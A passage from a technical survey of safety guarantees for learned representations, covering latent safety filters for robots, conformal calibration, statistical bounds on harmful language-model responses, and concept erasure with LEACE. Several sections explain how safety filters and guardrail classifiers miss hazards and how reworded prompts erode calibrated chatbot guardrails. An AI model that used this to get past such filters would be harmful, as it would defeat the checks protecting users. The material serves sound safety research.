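The condition on unlimited harm matters because a certificate can exist when the harm is bounded. Mootz and colleagues replace the safety function with s = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·tanh(x₂). Since tanh never exceeds 1, the hidden variable x₂ can't lower safety by more than ℓ, however large it becomes. This makes h(z) = 1 − z − ℓ a certificate. With ℓ = 0.5, keeping z at or below 0.5 guarantees safety even though x₂ is still hidden and still grows without bound.

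A certificate can be useless even when harm is bounded. Applying tanh to the whole original safety function, instead of to x₂, leaves the same states safe and unsafe, but no state now scores below −1, so the constant function h = −1 is technically a certificate. This function never reaches zero, so a filter based on it would refuse everything. Whether a certificate exists thus depends partly on the scale the designer chose for safety. The practical test is whether a certificate can be non-negative anywhere, which requires a fibre with no unsafe reachable states.

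### The fibre defect

When the harm on each fibre is limited, Mootz and colleagues derive a guarantee from a quantity they call the fibre defect. Choose a reference state on each fibre, x_z. The defect D(z) is the largest value of

s(x_z) − s(x)

over the reachable states x on the fibre. It measures how far true safety can fall below its value at the reference state. States that are safer than the reference state don't count.

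The barrier must also be calibrated, which means that h(z) does not exceed s(x_z) on any fibre. The guarantee then takes three steps.

1. The system is at some reachable state x on the fibre of z, so s(x) ≥ s(x_z) − D(z) by the definition of the defect.
2. By calibration, s(x_z) ≥ h(z).
3. Therefore s(x) ≥ h(z) − D(z).

True safety is at least the barrier value h minus the fibre defect. If the latent model is inexact, h may fall as low as −Lε/α, so the lowest possible true safety is −(Lε/α + D), where D is the largest defect over all reachable fibres. Because this bound is negative, the theorem limits how unsafe the system can become but doesn't guarantee safety. To get a guarantee, the designer has to subtract both Lε/α and D from the barrier and make the filter enforce the result. The designer must also recheck the barrier condition at the new boundary, because a controller that can hold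 the system at the old boundary can't necessarily hold it at the new one.

The two-variable system illustrates the margin. Let a = 0.8, c = 0 and ℓ = 0.5, with no action, x₁ starting at 0.5 and x₂ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent state stays at 0.5, so the barrier value 1 − z is 0.5 throughout. The hidden variable x₂ drifts towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds its highest starting value, 0.8. With the reference state at x₂ = 0, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. True safety is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and it is exactly 0.1 at the start of a run with x₂ = 0.8.

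Weaker damping uses up the guarantee while the barrier value stays at 0.5:

| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fibre defect | Barrier value minus defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | None | Infinite | No guarantee |

A narrower range of starting states would reduce the defect at a = 0.8, but not below about 0.31, because the hidden variable drifts to 0.625 wherever it starts. Stability makes the defect finite but not necessarily small. At a = 0.25, the hidden variable is stable but still settles at a dangerous level.

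Few real systems allow such an exact calculation, so Mootz and colleagues give a general bound for hidden variables whose differences shrink at a rate of at least a. If the hidden part starts within V₀ of zero and the rest of the system pushes it at a rate of at most κ, no fibre is wider than 2(V₀ + κ/a). The defect is at most this width times the fastest rate at which safety changes along the fibre. For the case a = 0.8, where V₀ = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, the bound is 1.43, while the exact defect is 0.4. The barrier value of 0.5 is smaller than the bound, so a designer relying on the bound could not confirm the safety guarantee, even though it holds.

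### Detectability in linear systems

In a linear system, a variable that doesn't affect the latent state now may affect it later, so looking at the latent state at one moment isn't enough to tell which variables stay hidden. The variables that matter are those that never affect it. Some of these decay on their own, and others grow.

Mootz and colleagues prove that if true safety doesn't involve any growing direction hidden by the encoder, the defect is finite and every calibrated barrier transfers with a finite margin. They call this condition safety-detectability. When it fails, no continuous certificate exists. Safety-detectability is weaker than detectability in standard control theory, which requires that the encoder hide no growing direction, even one that is irrelevant to safety.

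The result assumes, among other things, that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden direction is neutral, neither growing nor dying away. Under these assumptions, the test needs only the encoder, the system's equations and the safety function, so an engineer can run it before training a controller. If the test fails, changing the controller won't help, because two states with the same latent history always receive the same actions. A pass, such as that of the system with a = 0.25, shows only that the margin is finite.

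### A cart that balances a pole

A cart balancing a pole on a track shows the same failure. The track extends 2 metres each way from the centre, and true safety is 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. Mootz and colleagues first used an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on these two quantities and the applied force, but not on the cart's position or speed. The latent model is therefore exact, and a controller can balance the pole from the latent state.

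They simulated two runs with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. In the first, the cart started at rest in the centre. In the second, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent histories were identical, and so were the model's errors. The carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8. For more than seven seconds, only the second cart was off the track, and the two runs could not be told apart from their latent histories.

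That encoder was designed to fail, so to study learned encoders they trained 30 pairs of small networks, with matching random seeds, to compress the four numbers describing the cart and pole into two. Both networks in a pair learned to predict the latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. One also had a safety readout, an extra loss term that penalised it if a linear function of the latent state could not recover the cart's position. They counted a bound as usable if the highest value of the calibrated barrier exceeded the sum of the estimated margins for model error and the fibre defect.

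| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovering the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average estimate of the model error ε | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimate of the fibre defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The table leaves out one encoder without the readout because its cart left the track in a test run. Model error did not indicate which encoders had a usable bound. The two groups' errors overlapped widely, and the average was higher in the group with usable bounds. An engineer who chose between these encoders by the accuracy of their latent dynamics could easily have chosen one without a usable bound. The two groups' estimated defects, however, did not overlap.

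The count of 29 also depends on the barrier rate α, which the researchers set to 4. At α = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the readout had a usable bound, and at α = 8 all of them did. The fibre defects of these encoders were so small that the model-error margin, Lε/α, weakened the bounds more than the defects did. The encoders without the readout had no usable bounds at any rate tested.

The carts behaved almost equally well, as 59 of the 60 encoders kept them on the track. The encoders differed in what an engineer could conclude from the latent state. In the excluded case, one run reached the edge of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26.

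These estimates do not certify any of the encoders. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defect partly by comparing visited states with nearly equal latent points, which can miss states that no run visited. They also searched along the fibre for less safe states, but this search can miss separate pieces of the fibre or include states that the system can't reach. They checked the calibration only at the sampled states, and the controllers they tested were not filters enforcing the shifted barrier that the theorem requires.

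The setting was also favourable because the encoders received the true physical state instead of images, and the readout's target was the variable that defines safety. Nobody has a comparable variable for sweets that are about to spill, and a designer who could reliably measure the cart's position could give it directly to the filter.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) produced failures of this kind on a real robot arm and distinguished two causes. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it has happened, but earlier observations don't show that it is coming.

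In the test of the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained on both colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter trained on colour images alone failed to lift it in 85% of trials. A safe pan can look much like one that is too hot in colour images, so the encoder may map both to the same latent point.

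Kim and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each kind of image removes. Colour images removed about 22% and infrared images 80%. Most of this difference is not visible in ordinary accuracy. A simple classifier on the colour images was right 87% of the time, mainly because most moments are safe. When safe and unsafe moments counted equally, its accuracy was 63%.

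In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images clearly showed a spill once rice had landed on the plate. But the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill before more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Neither task needs a variable that grows without limit. The amount of rice in the bottle is constant until it spills, and a pan on a hotplate approaches a steady temperature. A certificate may well exist in both cases, such as one that permits only small tilts, but it would also rule out some safe actions. When Kim and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold until both filters let about one full bottle in eight spill, the filter with touch still allowed 60% of the harmless pours from an empty bottle,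 while the colour-only filter allowed 18%.

### More sensors

Of the three remedies considered here, only a new sensor adds information about the present state, as the infrared camera and the touch sensor both did. But the fibres shrink only if the encoder preserves what the sensor measures.

To get the benefit of the infrared camera without installing it on the final system, Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its encoder held no more information about the current safety label than before, about 15% by the same measure, and it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with a real infrared camera. They attribute the successful lifts to the model learning more about the effects of actions during the extra training, in particular that lifting the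 pan reduces the risk. The colour-only filter also intervened, but it usually responded by leaving the pan where it was.

Handling sensor error more carefully addresses a different problem. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimated state with a set of states that the sensors can't rule out, passes the whole set through the encoder, and uses the lowest barrier value in the result. In simulation, a drone carrying a hanging load got through a gate safely in all five scenarios with this method, compared with one for the ordinary method and two for a fixed safety margin. In 4.1% of the individual checks, the barrier was non-negative at the estimated state but negative somewhere in the set.

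This method can't reveal differences that the encoder discards. In the two-variable system with a = 0.8, the uncertain states have x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. The encoder maps all of them to the point z = 0.5, so the lowest barrier value in the encoded set is 0.5, while true safety can be as low as 0.1. The drone results are also experimental, and Wu and colleagues report that their latent model's error is too large for the transfer theorem to guarantee safety for any of their three barriers.

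### Memory

Memory helps when the hidden variable affects later observations. For example, two successive images can show how fast an object is moving, which a single image can't. In the two-variable system, memory makes it possible to recover the hidden variable whenever c is not zero, because the rate of change of z can be calculated from successive values, but it adds no information when c = 0.

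Information can be hard to extract even when the encoder's input contains it. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) gave an encoder for the cart and pole successive camera images and direct measurements of position and speed. When they removed the direct measurements, every controller failed in every trial, although the images in principle show the motion. Dreamer, the world model in the wax experiment, also carries information from one frame to the next, but the colour-only filter still failed.

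The theory does not yet cover such models. Mootz and colleagues assume an encoder that depends only on the current state, and they leave encoders with memory as an open problem. They also leave open how much history an observer needs, and how low the noise must be, as the trace of the hidden variable becomes fainter.

### A changed training loss

If the observations contain the missing information, whether the encoder keeps it depends on the training loss. Many recent world models are trained to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Their loss includes a term that spreads the latent points out, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping everything to one point.

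Toso and colleagues prove that this recipe can fail for an unstable system. In a linear system, a controller that acts on the latent state can stabilise the physical state only if the encoder keeps every direction in which the state does not decay on its own. Yet the loss can reach its minimum with an encoder that drops all of these directions and keeps only the stable part of the state. Because the future of the stable part does not depend on the rest, the latent model predicts it perfectly, and rescaling it satisfies the spreading term. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the encoder kept the directions needed for stabilisation.

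Their remedy is to make a second network reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a short sequence. If the reconstruction is exact, the encoder cannot have dropped any direction that the actions can reach within that sequence. On the cart and pole, a simple linear controller designed from the latent model succeeded in none of ten trials with the standard loss and in all ten with action reconstruction. Action reconstruction also increased the average distance covered by a simulated two-legged walker from less than one metre to 9.15 metres.

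In the cart-and-pole test, planners that search over sequences of actions also succeeded with the standard encoder. The failure therefore came from the linear approximation near the balance point, and it doesn't show that the encoder had lost the information. Toso and colleagues also conclude from tests with pre-trained image encoders that their loss can't recover what a frozen encoder has already discarded. This must be true in principle, because no later layer can separate two inputs with identical latents. But their measurements suggest another cause as well. The frozen encoder that failed magnified small physical changes about 25 times, while the one that succeeded barely changed their size.

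Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, reach the same negative result for latent prediction over any number of steps. They propose reconstructing the full physical state from latent predictions many steps ahead. If the encoder drops a direction that decays, the average error over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but the error from dropping a direction that persists or grows does not average out. With a long enough horizon, the best encoder therefore keeps the directions a controller needs. For linear systems, they prove that a suitable controller designed on the resulting latent model stabilises the real system.

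In the main simulation, a flexible arm with a 40-number state had to stand upright. A controller based on long-range reconstruction raised it from a deep bend, while one based on latent prediction let it hit the ground within half a second. In the linear version, reconstruction over 10 steps or fewer never produced a stabilising controller, but reconstruction over 20 steps almost always did. Latent prediction usually failed, though it worked consistently over several horizons with one choice of spreading term. The theorem proves that bad minima exist, but not that training always finds them. Training can also miss the good minima. When the arm had three unstable directions, training from ordinary random starts captured all three in none of 80 runs at each horizon, while training from a specially chosen starting point captured them in all 80.

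An encoder that keeps the information needed for stabilisation can still lose information needed for safety. In the two-variable system with a = 0.25, the hidden variable settles by itself, so the system can still be stabilised if the encoder drops it. But the fibre defect is 1, twice the barrier value. Lutkus and colleagues list training losses that preserve safety information as an open problem. They also assume access to the full physical state during training, which a robot that learns from camera images doesn't have.

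Action reconstruction can also fail, because the loss does little to preserve information about things the robot's actions don't affect. In a maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, an encoder trained with this loss mapped scenes that differed only in an obstacle's position to almost identical latent points, even though the obstacle was visible in the images. Adding safety labels to the world model's own loss changed little, but a separate encoder trained only on the labels did preserve information about the obstacle.

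## Guarantees calibrated on real outcomes

All the guarantees so far start from a property of the representation and need an argument that extends it to behaviour. An engineer can also start from behaviour, using the representation only to score how dangerous a situation looks and setting the alarm threshold from past cases with known outcomes. This doesn't require a proof that the score measures danger. If the encoder has dropped something important, the scores separate safe from unsafe cases poorly, and the threshold has to be stricter to compensate.

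### The conformal threshold

Engineers usually set such a threshold by conformal calibration. Suppose a filter gives every proposed action a score, higher for actions that look more dangerous, and refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold τ. A hazard is an action that actually leads to failure. The engineer collects n hazards not used in training and chooses a miss rate δ, the largest acceptable probability that the filter accepts a new hazard. The threshold τ is then the k-th smallest of the n hazards' scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

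The proof only counts ranks.

1. Sort the new hazard's score together with the n old ones. If the new hazard is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places.
2. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is below τ. At most k − 1 of the old scores can then be as low, so the new one is among the k lowest.
3. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ.

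With 598 hazards and δ = 0.02, δ(n + 1) is 11.98, which rounds down to k = 11. The threshold is therefore the 11th smallest score, and the probability of a miss is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. With fewer than 49 hazards, k would be zero and the method would give no threshold at this miss rate. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 hazards.

The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. If the scores were random numbers, the filter would satisfy the bound by refusing about 98% of all actions, including safe ones. A better representation therefore lets the filter refuse fewer safe actions, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

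Kim and colleagues calibrated their rice-pouring filters in this way, using 50 recorded spills and a miss rate of 12%. The filter with a touch sensor could allow any movement with a predicted spill probability below 24%. The camera-only filter had to stop the arm at 2%, because its model had given probabilities that low to movements that caused spills. This stricter threshold is why it allowed so few of the harmless pours.

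### What the miss rate covers

The miss rate is an average over both new hazards and calibration sets. An engineer has only one calibration set, which may happen to give a threshold that is too lenient. With 598 independent hazards and the 11th smallest score as the threshold, the true miss rate would lie between about 1.0% and 2.8% for 90% of calibration sets, and above 2% for roughly a third of them. To be 95% confident that the chosen threshold itself misses at most 2% of hazards, the engineer can use the 7th smallest score instead, though this causes more refusals.

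The miss rate is the share of hazards that a filter accepts. The share of accepted actions that are hazards also depends on how common hazards are. Suppose a filter accepts 2% of hazards and 70% of safe actions. If one proposed action in ten is a hazard, about 0.3% of accepted actions are hazards. If nine in ten are hazards, that share rises to about 20% with the same miss rate.

Step 1 of the proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new cases were equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy it if the engineer fixes the score before looking at the calibration cases. Hazards from the same robot run usually resemble each other, so they should not count as independent draws.

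A change of setting can break the assumption. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, a 2026 paper, a language model answers by itself only when its stated confidence passes a threshold. The thresholds were chosen to keep errors below 20% on one set of exam-style questions. On another set, the error rates of all five models tested exceeded that limit by 1 to 31 percentage points.

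### How much a representation forces a filter to refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues propose a way to compare representations before anyone builds a filter on them. Their measure uses logged transitions, each consisting of a latent state, an action and a label for whether the outcome was safe. Two logged transitions almost never lie on the same fibre, so the method groups similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

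A filter that makes one decision per cell and must accept none of the logged hazards has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe transitions in that cell. It can accept all the other cells. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

For example, take three cells with the following contents:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
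|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 59 |

The overlap is 40%, and 30 points of it come from the single hazard in cell B. A filter allowed to miss 2% of hazards could accept cell B, since missing one hazard in 60 is a miss rate of 1.7%. It would then refuse only 10% of the safe transitions. A high overlap is a warning about the representation, but it can greatly overstate how much a calibrated filter will refuse.

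The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. It is useful for comparing encoders only when they have the same number of cells, and even then the grouping may reflect features unrelated to safety.

### Three encoders in a maze

The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with one block placed at random in each run. The ball's sensors reported its position and speed, but the block appeared only in the camera images. Each action consisted of five pushes. When the filter rejected an action, the ball braked. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

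Mootz and colleagues built three filters. The first used the latent state of the planner's world model, which they had trained without safety labels. For the second, they added the labels to the world model's training. The third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, while the planner kept its original world model. They calibrated each filter at δ = 0.02 on 598 hazards, one from each recorded run that contained a hazard.

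| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals the planner reached with the filter | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as the theorem predicts, and the two rates above 2% are within sampling error. But the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, because its encoder retained almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent gave the same output for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs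 and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

The average can hide this failure because most hazards involve walls, and the ball's position and speed largely predict those hazards. If the block caused a tenth of all hazards, for instance, a miss rate of 15.3% for these and 0.3% for the rest would average 1.8%. An engineer who knows about the problem can set a threshold from block hazards alone, which again takes at least 49 examples for the same target miss rate. A filter that can't detect the block would then have to reject many more safe actions. This remedy also works only for kinds of hazard that someone has identified.

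Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter that used the separate encoder, it reached just as many goals, and only 6% of runs ended against a wall and 1% against the block. The other two filters braked so often that the planner usually ran out of time, which also explains why it touched walls even less often with them.

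Refusals depend on the classifier as well as on the information in the latent state. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the exact positions of the ball and the block, which contain all the relevant information, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the learned safety latent. They say that their results compare the classifiers they trained, not the best possible classifier for each latent. At a miss rate of 20%, the three filters each refused about 4% of safe actions.

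### Planners and people who respond to the filter

The 2% bound in the maze covers random actions, because the hazards used for calibration came from random actions. The planner's proposed actions are a different population, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to them for future work.

A planner can also select for the filter's mistakes without being designed to. Suppose it considers 100 hazardous shortcuts, the filter wrongly accepts two of them, and the planner replans after every rejection. If no safe route scores as high, the planner will keep proposing shortcuts until it reaches one of those two. The robot then has an accident, even though the filter misses only 2% of the hazards.

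The planner's surroundings may also react to it. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car driving near a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car plans around a tube, a region that should contain the pedestrian's whole path with 90% probability. When they calibrated the tube's radius on pedestrians who did not react to the car and never updated the radius, the share of paths inside the tube fell to nearly zero, because the car's plan changed how the pedestrians moved.

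To fix this, they recalibrate after each change of plan and enlarge the tube before the next one. They enlarge it by the size of the change in the car's actions times a sensitivity constant, which bounds how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response. The radius settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the outdated tube, and coverage stayed at its target. This method needs a bound on how people react, which is at least as hard to obtain as the Lipschitz constants of a network. In a second simulation, with five other drones, even the outdated calibration caused no collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the drones' training, which had taught them to avoid one another, so the planner's changes had little effect on them.

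People who adapt to a decision rule cause the same difficulty. A bank's lending threshold decides who gets a loan, and having a loan changes a person's chance of default. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study the equilibrium where the rule and the population stop changing each other. If the rule in use is close to the equilibrium rule, the loss of coverage at equilibrium is at most the distance between the two rules times the sensitivity of the data to the rule.

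In the lending example, the sensitivity is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. With an effect of 0.2 and a density of 2, the sensitivity is 0.4. A threshold that is off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 lowers coverage by at most two percentage points, so a 90% guarantee becomes 88%.

The number of cases needed grows with 1/(1 − sensitivity)², so a sensitivity of 0.5 requires four times as many cases as a sensitivity of 0, and 0.9 requires a hundred times as many. At a sensitivity of 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage for every such population unless it sometimes returns every possible answer. The proof compares two populations, one with outcomes slightly above the model's predictions and one with outcomes slightly below. The two look almost identical at any given moment, but repeated retraining drives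 their outcomes to opposite extremes.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also consider people who change their own features to get a better decision, and find that the sensitivity rises as such changes get easier. Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, so calibrating a threshold on last month's attacks on a chatbot gives only weak evidence of how it will perform on next month's.

### Conformal control from pixels

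Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, build conformal calibration into the planner. Their robot plans in the latent space of a world model learned from images. They use held-out transitions to calculate how large the model's prediction errors usually are, and the planner uses these error sizes to build a tube of possible latent states around its plan. It accepts a plan only if a classifier classifies the entire tube as safe. They calibrate the classifier separately, on images that violate the safety constraint.

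For a plan of T steps, the method calibrates each step at a miss rate of δ/T. The chance that at least one error exceeds its bound is then at most δ, so the latent state stays in the tube throughout the plan with probability at least 1 − δ. For a ten-step plan with a total miss rate of 10%, each step is calibrated at 1%.

The theorem assumes that the errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors, which came from expert demonstrations and other scripted movements. To make this more plausible, the planner keeps the tube inside a region that contains 90% of the calibration states, but it can still choose unusual actions in familiar states. The theorem also treats the world model as linear near the plan and doesn't account for the error this introduces. Its guarantee covers only the latent state, so the classifier's mistakes are an additional risk.

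The experimental results are much better than the guarantee. In one simulated task, two robot arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The rope cleared it in all 35 runs, compared with 69% to 78% of runs for planners that ignored prediction errors and 37% for a latent safety filter like the one Nakamura and colleagues developed. Nath and colleagues had set the miss rate for this task at 0.4, so the theorem allows failure in 40% of plans even if that rate applies to a whole plan rather than to each step.

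### Counting failures directly

The 35 successful runs support a stronger statement than the theorem does. If the true probability of failure were p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p at which this chance falls to 5% is an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 35 runs, the bound is 8.2%. It applies only to runs whose starts and goals are drawn the same way, but it requires no assumptions about the encoder, the world model or the classifier.

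This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. When some runs fail, the upper bound is the value of p that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Three failures in 1,000 runs give an upper bound of 0.77%. Unlike the Gaussian-mixture coverage figures for guardrail classifiers, the method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve.

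Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the interval to a language model's responses to one fixed prompt. If none of 1,000 independently sampled responses is harmful, the probability of a harmful response is below 0.30% with 95% confidence. Their own formula also uses part of the 5% error allowance for a lower bound, which raises the figure to 0.37%.

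If none of the sampled responses is harmful, however, the lower bound is zero, so sampling can't distinguish a very rare failure from an impossible one. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harmful responses and compute the exact probability of each by multiplying the model's next-token probabilities. The sum of these probabilities over the distinct harmful responses found is a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful response, and it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

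The method uses the hidden layers only to direct this search. It calculates the average difference between the activations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then extends the partial responses that are both probable and well aligned with the direction of that difference. If the direction doesn't represent harm at all, the search finds fewer harmful responses and the lower bound is smaller but still correct, so this use of a representation doesn't depend on any of the premises of transfer.

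In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with 1,000 generated tokens allowed per method. Ordinary sampling produced only about 70 responses within that limit. None was harmful, which gave an upper bound of about 5% on the probability of a harmful response. At one setting, the search proved a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 1.7 million. The true value could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000. The search can prove that a model is not perfectly safe, but lowering the upper bound requires more samples.

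Both bounds also depend on the test for harm. In three of the four experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed words or phrases. This test flagged some responses that surrounded a listed term with warnings, and it would miss a harmful answer that used none of the listed terms. The search does not rely on the premise called Meaning for the hidden layer, but the bounds still rely on it for the text.

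A bound for one prompt covers only that prompt. *Lumos* (2025) instead draws prompts at random from a specified distribution and applies the same interval to the results. As with knowledge continuity, a guarantee about the average over prompts offers little protection against an attacker who chooses them.

Trying several versions of a system on the same test cases also weakens the bound, because the best result is partly luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which chooses instructions for a language model that screens messages, accounts for this by dividing the allowed chance of error among the candidate instructions. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, so the upper bound on the miss rate of a candidate that misses none of 1,000 attacks rises from 0.30% to 0.60%.

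*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a system must withhold a minimum share of answers, whatever score it uses. If a share μ of the model's answers is wrong and at most a share a of the released answers may be wrong, the system must withhold at least (μ − a)/(1 − a) of all answers. With 30% wrong answers and a limit of 5%, this is 26%. A system with a perfect score would reach this minimum by withholding only wrong answers, but one whose score comes from a representation that mixes right and wrong answers has to withhold more.

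## Guarantees that a concept has been erased from a layer

The certificates so far concern where a representation lies and how it moves. Others guarantee that a representation lacks certain information. For example, an employer that screens job applications with a neural network might edit the activations at one layer to remove all information about gender. If the edited activations are statistically independent of gender, so is everything the network computes from them alone. The main premise left to check would then be Cut. But the best-known methods guarantee only something much weaker than independence.

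### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor predicts a concept, such as gender, from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The activations *linearly guard* the concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear guardedness holds exactly when the mean activation vector is the same for every value of the concept, or equivalently, when every activation has zero covariance with the concept.

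1. With a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss of the average prediction for that class.
2. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class mean.
3. If the class means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess.

Conversely, if two class means differ, a predictor can improve on the best constant guess by putting a small weight on the direction of the difference.

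### The LEACE edit

LEACE makes the class means equal with a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation vector, so x − μ is the deviation of x from the mean. The matrix W whitens this deviation by rescaling the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the concept. A concept with two values has just one such direction. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

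P keeps all of the whitened activations' covariance with the concept, so the subtracted part has the same covariance with the concept as x does, and subtracting it from x leaves none. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other edit that multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant removes this covariance with a smaller mean squared change.

In one of their examples, the first activation x₁ and the concept z are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The second activation is x₂ = x₁ + z. Setting x₂ to zero removes the concept, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces x₂ with x₁, which subtracts only z and gives a mean squared change of 1.

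The means and covariances are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee is exact only for that sample. This matters for audits that use a probe, a small classifier that tests whether activations contain a concept. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that after LEACE, a linear probe scores exactly at chance by construction if it is trained and tested on the data used to fit the edit, so this result is no evidence about new data.

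### A concept that linear predictors miss

A representation can have the same mean for every value of a concept and still contain a lot of information about that concept. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product. Both variables have mean 0 whether the product is 1 or −1, but together they determine it exactly.

| x₁ | x₂ | Concept x₁x₂ | Absolute value of x₁ + x₂ |
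|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard the concept and LEACE leaves them unchanged. Yet the last column identifies the concept perfectly, and the next layer can compute that column with two ReLU units, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

A linear rule can still beat guessing here when measured by accuracy, which doesn't correspond to a convex loss. The rule "the concept is 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1" is right for three of the four points. Rare extreme values can make the problem worse. If an activation is 1 for 90% of one class and −9 for the rest, and the other class has the same values with the signs reversed, both means are zero but the activation's sign identifies the class 90% of the time. *LEACE* states in summary that the edit prevents all linear classifiers from detecting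 a concept, but this is true only for convex losses, not for accuracy.

Real image encoders also retain concepts in nonlinear form. He et al. applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four encoders, removing attributes such as high cheekbones. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a random photograph with the attribute gets a higher score than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, while small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

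### Decisions based on a guarded layer

Engineers often erase a concept from a network's last hidden layer and then train a linear classifier on the result for another task, such as predicting a person's profession. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether the classifier's decisions can still reveal the concept. The paper defines a layer as log-linearly guarded if logistic regression can't predict the concept from it.

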